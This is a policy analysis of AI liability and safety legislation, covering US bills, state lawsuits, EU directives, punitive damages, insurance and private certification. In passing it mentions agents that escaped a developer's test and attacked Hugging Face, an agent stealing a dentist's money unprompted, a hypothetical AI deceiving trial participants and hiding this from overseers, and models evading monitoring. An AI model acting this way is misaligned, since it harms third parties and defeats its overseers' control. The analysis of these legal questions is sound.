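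The German and Georgian judges took opposite views of how much a general warning excuses. A warning does little to protect strangers whom an agent attacks, because they never see it. None of these decisions establishes how well a developer must test or isolate an agent, which is what the developer would most need to know to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### State governments as plaintiffs

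States can sue when a lawsuit would be too expensive for individual victims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

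By August, more than a dozen attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. In November, California brought the suit already described, under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case is three weeks old, and no court has ruled on the claims.

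California's choice of laws avoids some of the dentist's difficulties. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the Attorney General can seek penalties for misleading statements without proving such a loss. The nuisance claim is less predictable. It covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the public, and states have often used it against industries whose products did widespread harm. A California appeals court upheld such a claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, and they later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

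The federal government has so far warned developers more than it has sued them. On 9 October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Eastland notes that the task force did not specify the consequences, and that existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the government to enforce these demands.

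### The AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act

The U.S. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by passing a statute. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

Under the last of these, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill's definition of harm also includes financial and reputational injury. This would remove the dentist's first obstacle and allow Hugging Face to claim the cost of its investigation. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue, and contracts could not waive these rights.

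The bill is less clear about what makes an AI system defective. A victim who alleges careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill does not repeat this requirement for strict liability, so judges would have to decide whether it applies there too. If it does, the dentist would still need to identify a safeguard the developer had omitted, which would make strict liability much less useful to her. The bill does treat "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not escape liability simply by arguing that nobody had programmed the agent to commit fraud.

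Its rules for businesses that use AI are more inventive. A court could dismiss the claim against a business that had neither substantially modified nor deliberately misused a system, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the business would have to pay instead. A shop using an agent from a foreign company with no American assets would risk having to pay for harm the agent caused, so it might prefer a supplier that could pay damages itself.

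Drug and Device Law objects that the bill's findings treat AI systems as a proven cause of harm, although no court had yet held a chatbot company liable. This is a reasonable criticism of the findings but a weak argument against the liability rules, because a victim would still have to prove causation in each case.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft focuses on AI agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The dentist would therefore not need to show that the company should have added a confirmation step.

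Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a narrower bill a week earlier. It covers hacking by AI agents and would make developers and operators liable in civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities. That is a negligence standard, so a court would still have to decide what counts as reasonable. The choice between these bills matters most when a developer has done everything experts currently recommend and an agent causes harm anyway. The victim would probably bear that loss under the Hawley-Murphy bill, and the developer would under Trahan's draft. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger.

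### Europe's two directives

The European Union considered two liability laws for AI and adopted one. The Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help people suing under their own country's fault-based law. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim proved that the company had breached a duty of care, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The company could have challenged that presumption.

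In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it did so that October. Its official reason was "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and the member states. Industry groups had called the directive unnecessary because the EU already had the AI Act and a new law on defective products. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation to make European companies more competitive. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that companies would face more legal uncertainty without common rules.

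The law that survived is the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces one from 1985 and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. The victim must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not fault. Several changes should make that easier:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
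- A court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that it is likely.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after sale from software updates it controls, or from its failure to provide necessary security updates.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer itself.

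Courts deciding whether a product is defective may also consider its ability to keep learning after release. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product takes on the liability.

The directive covers a much narrower range of harm than the AI LEAD Act. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A European family in Garcia's position would have a considerably easier case than she had. Hugging Face could not use the directive because it is a company, and the dentist could not because she lost only money.

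A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer whose model behaved in a new way would try this defence. Victims of an attack by AI agents would mostly have to rely on national negligence law, and the abandoned directive would have helped them with those claims.

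### Punitive damages for near misses

Ordinary damages equal the victim's loss, so they cannot deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, in a way that suggests the outcome could easily have been catastrophic.

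Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network and causes $10 million of damage. A jury finds that an incident of this kind had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 trillion divided by 10,000, or $100 million, so the total award is $110 million.

Out of 10,000 such incidents, one becomes the catastrophe, and the developer responsible cannot pay for it. The other 9,999 each lead to an extra $100 million in damages, or almost $1 trillion in total. Developers together therefore pay for the catastrophe in amounts they can afford, and each has a reason to spend up to $110 million to prevent one more incident.

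Weil gives the example of a clinical trial in which an AI system deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. Measured from the moment of deployment, the system also had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the court adds the expected loss of $2 billion, or $20 million per participant. If only one in five such deployments led to a successful lawsuit, the developer could expect to pay $400 million for a $2 billion risk, so the court would have to multiply the award by five.

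Existing law makes such awards difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil accepts could not be proved in most AI cases. State courts or legislatures could change that rule, but not the constitutional limit on excessive awards. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be acceptable. The hospital award is ten times the actual damages and the clinical trial award is 200 times. The Court has allowed higher multiples when a defendant nearly caused much greater harm. In 1993 it upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Weil would have to persuade the Court to extend that reasoning to harm that could have affected the whole world.

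A practical objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The award is proportional to that chance, so any error in the estimate makes the damages wrong by the same proportion.

| Jury's estimate of the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Punitive damages | Multiple of the hospital's $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
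| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | $100 billion | 10,000 |

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. A jury also has an advantage over a regulator, because it knows how the system failed. But the jury's task is harder, because it has to name a figure, while an official only has to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost.

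If some juries guess too high and others too low, the incentive could still be roughly right, because a developer planning ahead cares about the average award. The incentive would be wrong if juries erred consistently in one direction, for instance because jurors who had just heard from frightened hospital patients overestimated the danger. The scheme also becomes less effective where the danger is greatest, because a developer with $20 billion could not pay for a near miss with a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe (bottom row of the table).

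Another objection is that damages come too late. Weil answers that developers change their behaviour because they expect to pay, and recommends that legislatures announce the rule before the first case. This works only if small accidents usually come before large ones. Weil concedes that developers who don't expect small accidents first may take too many risks, and that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. For example, a hospital break-in and an engineered pandemic could require quite different safeguards.

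The scheme would not cover some harms. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out an unsafe system in response, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm. Damages would also do little to restrain governments. Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, notes that governments are often immune from lawsuits and that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. But if a privately developed agent misbehaves in small ways before it misbehaves in large ones, punitive damages, unlike ordinary damages, would give its developer a reason to care about the large ones.

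### When insurers reduce risk

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect companies, charge careful ones less, and refuse to cover those that ignore its conditions. But insurance also gives the companies that buy it less financial reason to be careful, an effect called moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares the two effects. Insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

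The precaution from the earlier example costs $500 million and halves a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. An insurer covering the full $200 billion could expect to save $1 billion in claims and could lower the premium by about that much, so the developer would take the precaution. If the insurer never checked whether the developer had taken it, the developer would save nothing on the premium by doing so. If the policy covered only $20 billion, the premium would fall by just $100 million, less than the precaution costs.

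Insurers have helped improve safety in some industries by writing safety codes, auditing companies and paying for research. In others they have charged too little to win customers, accepted compliance that existed only on paper, or encouraged companies to hide information that might help a victim in court. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent these accidents and optimistic founders tend to underestimate the risk of rare disasters.

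Insurers are unlikely to take on this role voluntarily. Commercial policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI more broadly. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. Since January 2026, standard forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. An exclusion leaves the company exposed to the full loss, so it creates no moral hazard. But no insurer will inspect the company, and victims may go uncompensated if the company cannot pay.

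Trout therefore recommends requiring a few large developers to carry insurance. The policies would focus on catastrophes and preferably come from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the same company would then supply the money and judge the risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

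Weil also favours compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as a model becomes more dangerous. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy its system. Insurers would in effect be issuing licences, and could lose money if they approved an unsafe system. However, several states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against the punitive damages Weil proposes. Unless legislators also changed that rule, insurers would have no financial interest in preventing near misses.

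Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American operators to carry insurance and limits what they owe after an accident. Each plant now buys about $500 million of coverage. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner contributes, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. That is less than a tenth of what Fukushima cost, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest.

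Nuclear plant operators have good reason to watch one another, since any accident would cost all of them money. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and rates plants, and the industry's jointly owned insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums. Kierans and colleagues think a limit on liability could similarly persuade AI developers to accept certification of their safety practices. Weil rejects the precedent because the limit leaves the public to pay for the worst accidents. He thinks this is tolerable for nuclear power, where engineers know how to make a plant safe, but not for AI, where nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable system is safe and developers need every incentive to find out.

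The operators of more than 90 American reactors share the cost of an accident at any one of them. Spreading the cost of an AI catastrophe this way would also be difficult because only a handful of developers could share it. These developers build similar systems, so one unknown flaw could affect several of them at once.

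## Laws and bills that combine the instruments

A duty to insure combines liability with a form of licensing, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate. Most serious AI safety bills combine more than two instruments. Each instrument has gaps that another can fill, and a legislator who needs votes can give up one part of a bill to keep the rest.

### What SB 1047 would have required

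California's SB 1047, introduced by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, was the first package of this kind to pass an American legislature. It covered models above the thresholds described earlier and new versions fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications.

The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable such harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this. The bill prohibited release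 if an unreasonable risk remained. Release did not need official approval, so the developer would have judged the risk itself and defended that judgement in court if the model caused harm.

An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Data centres would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

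The duties before release also applied to internal use, except for training and reasonable evaluation. OpenAI could therefore have run its hacking tests on the prototype in July 2026 without first assessing the risk of critical harm. It would still have needed a working way to shut the prototype down.

Only the Attorney General could have enforced the safety duties. Fines would have required a violation that caused injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, 100 times the maximum under SB 53. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, and victims would have kept their ordinary right to sue.

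Wiener had already made large concessions. In August 2024 legislators removed a proposed agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to it. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, which courts already apply in negligence cases. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had called the bill "a very sensible approach", according to Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047*.

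### The veto and what SB 53 left out

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

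The complaint about high-risk settings suits a law on hiring or credit better than one on severe harm, because someone seeking help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. The complaint about size has more merit, because OpenAI's o1-mini had shown earlier that month that a small model can code well. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its heavier duties only to companies with high revenue. Size was therefore probably not the decisive objection. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers.

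| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Follow the developer's own published framework |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Checks on data-centre customers | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
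| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes how Wiener built the new bill around similar duties. California gave up the design requirement and the duty of care but kept the documentation and reporting duties. Other legislators have since taken up some of the abandoned parts: Illinois requires audits, New York and Illinois use the 72-hour deadline, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown capability.

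### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

SB 1047 would have imposed its duties on every large developer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead give developers a reason to volunteer. The proposal works as follows:

- a government commission licenses several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards
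- a developer may choose one of these bodies, which certifies it and audits it every year
- a certified developer gets a safe harbour, meaning that victims cannot sue it for harm done by customers who misuse its models
- a developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate
- the commission can revoke the licence of a negligent private body, and all the developers it certified then lose their protection

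Ball doubts that a government regulator could keep up with the technology, and fears that a single regulator would attract lobbying from every group that AI threatens. A profession might press the regulator to require licensed humans to review AI's work. With several private bodies, developers could try different standards and officials could see which worked. Competing developers might break antitrust law if they exchanged safety research directly, but a private body could pass it between them.

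The safe harbour is based on the view that the person who misuses a tool should answer for the crime, just as nobody expects the phone company to pay when a fraudster robs people by telephone. Ball would therefore protect a certified developer if a user told an agent to steal the dentist's $40,000. If the agent stole the money without being told to, the dentist could still sue the developer, because the user would not have misused the agent. Ball expressly leaves developers liable when a model escapes from a test and harms strangers, so the safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI against a claim by Hugging Face.

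Whether the exchange makes people safer depends on the size of the harm. A developer with $20 billion could not pay most of the damages from a $200 billion catastrophe, so society loses little by shielding it from lawsuits, and gains if certification makes it take a precaution it would otherwise skip. For a $50 million theft, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a good reason to be careful, and a safe harbour removes it. Ball suggests as an option that protection could stop above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. That would preserve the incentive for harms between $500 million and the developer's total assets, but remove it for smaller harms, where liability works best.

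California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with the support of Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. A developer would have had a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if one of these organisations had certified its model. This defence was broader than the one in Ball's proposal, which covered only misuse by a customer. The bill did not pass in 2025.

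### Whether certifiers would compete to be lenient

Critics of both proposals fear that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. Developers would pay for their own certificates, so they would prefer a lenient certifier, and a strict one would lose business. Ball replies that a lenient certifier could lose its licence, which would leave its clients unprotected.

Suppose that following a strict certifier's standards costs a developer $200 million a year, while a lenient certifier's standards cost $50 million. A developer without protection would expect to pay *L* a year in damages for misuse, and *r* is the chance that the government revokes the lenient certifier's licence in a given year. The developer saves $150 million by choosing leniency and expects to lose *r · L*, so it will choose the strict certifier only if

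*r · L* > $150 million.

If *L* is $1 billion, the government would have to catch the lenient certifier more than 15% of the time to make the developer choose the strict one. If courts rarely blame developers for misuse and *L* is only $100 million, even certain revocation would not be enough, because the developer would not pay $200 million for protection worth $100 million. Certification can do little unless developers face a real threat of lawsuits. Revocation would also be difficult in practice if a certifier had half the industry as clients, because the commission might hesitate to remove the legal protection of so many companies at once.

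Experience with other inspectors supports the critics. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose which private garage tests their car. In 2013 they reported that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and that drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. Other people breathe most of the pollution from a car that should have failed. The harm from a wrongly certified AI system would likewise fall mostly on people other than the certifier and its client.

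The government can change this without doing the testing itself. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it does not show how much each contributed, but it suggests that a market for certifiers could work if developers did not choose and pay them. Repeating a test of an AI model is harder than repeating a pollution measurement, because competent testers may disagree about what the test should be.

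Supporters of private testing see that difficulty as a reason to have several testers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and that licensing private verifiers would bring money and talent to a field of small groups such as METR and Apollo Research. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, supported the FRONTIER Act because it would create a "competitive market of independent verifiers". If the law lets developers choose their verifier, it would need random checks like those in Gujarat.

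### Preemption as a bargaining chip

Large developers would rather follow one national rule than many state rules, and only Congress can give them a national rule. Members of Congress who want federal safety duties can therefore offer to preempt state laws if developers accept those duties.

The first attempt at preemption offered almost nothing in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium before passing the bill.

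On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan offered a more serious exchange of federal standards for preemption in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international cooperation, according to the Cato Institute.

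Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those the states require. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, private verification organisations licensed by CAISI would have audited them. The federal rules would have been stricter than California's in some ways, including these audits and a maximum fine that Roll Call gives as $1 million a day rather than per violation. If a court treated a 30-day breach as one violation, California's limit would be $1 million and the federal limit $30 million.

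The draft would have been weaker in other ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that it covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws impose some duties on developers with no revenue at all. A laboratory with billions in investment but no revenue would have had no duties under the draft, and the states could not have filled that gap for three years. The draft's definition of a reportable incident did not require actual harm, so it would have covered more near misses than the state laws do. But it left out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which California's law covers.

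Opponents objected mainly to the loss of future state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Illinois's stricter law had come only about ten months after California's, and the draft would block such changes for three years, a long time for this technology. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its preemption of state laws.

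In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued for a clear national framework that would protect Americans and support innovation. A single rule would be simpler, but frontier developers would benefit only modestly because the three state laws already have much in common. The stronger argument for the exchange is that it would extend audits and safety frameworks to developers anywhere in the country, including those a state might struggle to reach.

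In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety and consumer groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress should not give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

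### The federal texts of 2026

The table compares the June draft with four later texts. Schiff's MONITOR Act, the licensing bill described earlier, would also leave stronger state laws in force.

| Text | System standards | Testing | Blocking power | Liability and fines | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan draft, June) | Developers write their own frameworks | Audits by licensed private verifiers | None reported | Fines up to $1 million a day | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
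| FRONTIER Act (July), as revised by December | No binding federal standards | Licensed private verifiers | Yes | Trahan's separate CLAIM Act covers liability | Stronger laws survive |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | In dispute | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Duty of care; who could sue is not reported | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | None reported | Registered private evaluators, whom developers may pay | Only for an imminent risk above a high threshold | None reported | Displaces some laws |
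| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Liability for models' unintended actions; civil penalties | Stronger laws survive |

The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced it on 23 July, using the June draft's provisions on oversight of frontier developers. It would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Unlike the June draft, Trahan's revised version sets a minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to him.

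A bill can attract some Republican support without preempting state law. One of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican who wants her state to keep its own safeguards. But a bill would need many more Republican votes to survive a presidential veto.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan, citing a Reuters report, their proposed duty of care would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The duty is close to the one in SB 1047, but the government could block a dangerous model as well as fine its developer. Preemption would therefore bring much more in return than it did in June. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. No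 text had appeared by mid-September, and the states would give up known laws for a duty whose meaning courts would take years to settle.

In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the Senate bill as far from a deal and reported Democratic fears that Republicans would push their own bill through Congress in the weeks after the election. Those weeks are now running out, and Democrats have little reason to accept broad preemption in December because they take control of both chambers in January. To pass laws after that, they will still need President Trump's signature or many Republican votes, so preemption will keep some of its value in later negotiations.

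### Anthropic's draft and its threshold for blocking a model

The developer Anthropic also took part in the bargaining. It showed lawmakers a confidential draft bill, and Politico published details of it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the draft's terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

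The numbers come from SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for, long before a catastrophe is close. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act. The word "imminent" matters most in that limit. A new model with a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe within the next two years has an expected cost of $2 billion, yet an official might be unable to show that any harm was imminent.

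The attack on Hugging Face involved agents evading their developer's controls, but it would not have met the threshold because it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. An official could have blocked the prototype only by showing that it was about to do something much worse. The June order against Anthropic's own models would also have been hard to justify, because the company found that weaker public models could reproduce the most serious result.

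Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* noted that the draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop one. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after June. Rasser's plan would give much of the same protection through short deadlines, written findings and court review, without requiring officials to wait until a disaster is near.

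An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft reflected "sensible policies" the company had been urging on federal and state lawmakers since June. After some safety advocates reacted angrily, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act uses more of the instruments than any other text in the table. Its sponsors are Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented an outline of the bill on 19 November, and the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the outline, the bill would include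 safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties similar to those in the state laws. The draft adds safety standards set by the government and would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. This matters because most licensing proposals miss models that are never sold. Such testing would not have fully settled the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and a company could argue that a model under test is not yet deployed. But a resident evaluator might have questioned the test environment or noticed the attack sooner than OpenAI, which took ten days. Like USDA's resident meat inspectors, evaluators without real technical skill might be unable to tell a good safety plan from a bad one. The government would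 also have to rotate them so that they did not become too close to the companies.

The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues, who quote these terms from the draft, conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human direction.

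An input such as training compute is easy to measure, but limiting it controls only part of the growth. Ball put improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year in 2025. Suppose a given amount of computing does about four times as much after a year. If CAISI let a company triple its training compute each year, its effective compute would grow twelvefold, and even with no increase allowed it would grow fourfold. Limiting capabilities directly avoids this problem but creates others. A developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it, and a company that measures its own progress has a reason to choose a test on which progress looks slow.

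A rule on human oversight is probably easier to write. CAISI might require a named employee to approve each large training run and any change that an AI system proposes to its own safeguards. Inspectors could check that the approvals exist, but it would be much harder to check that the employee understood what they were approving. A manager, for example, may approve a recruitment tool's rejections without reading the applications.

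The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help the dentist whose identity an agent stole unprompted, and would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The provision is compatible with Ball's safe harbour, which concerns deliberate misuse by customers and leaves developers liable for escaped models. Legislators could therefore offer developers some protection against claims over their customers' crimes if they accept strict liability for what their models do unprompted.

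Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other duties would begin only 18 months after the act passed. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. However, Europe's standards were late, which suggests that a government that must hire evaluators and write standards for a new kind of test may well need 18 months. Congress could still set a much earlier start for duties that do not depend on new standards, including incident reports and liability. Until the standards exist, the government would have to rely mainly on its emergency power, with few agreed criteria for using it.

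### Open models under a combined law

Critics of SB 1047 claimed that it would ban open-source AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* replied that people were misrepresenting the text, and the shutdown duty did exempt copies outside the developer's control. But the critics had some grounds for concern, because the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modifications costing less than $10 million would not enable critical harm. Anybody who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards for far less than that, so a company publishing a model near the frontier would have had to show that it was reasonably safe without safeguards.

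The SAFE AI Act is more vulnerable to the same criticism, because an official could refuse a release, knowing that published weights cannot be recalled. Ball notes that developers of open models cannot monitor how people use them or guarantee that safeguards stay in place. If the federal standards required either monitoring or such a guarantee, no open model could meet them, and the law would end the open release of frontier models without explicitly banning it.

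Supporters can answer that the standards would apply only to frontier models, so companies could still publish less capable ones. The government could also set standards for what a model can do after someone has modified it, and an open model could pass these if its training data had left out the most dangerous material. Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But the act would still ban a developer from publishing an open model that is among the most capable in the world and fails such a test. The sponsors would have to argue that the danger justifies the ban.

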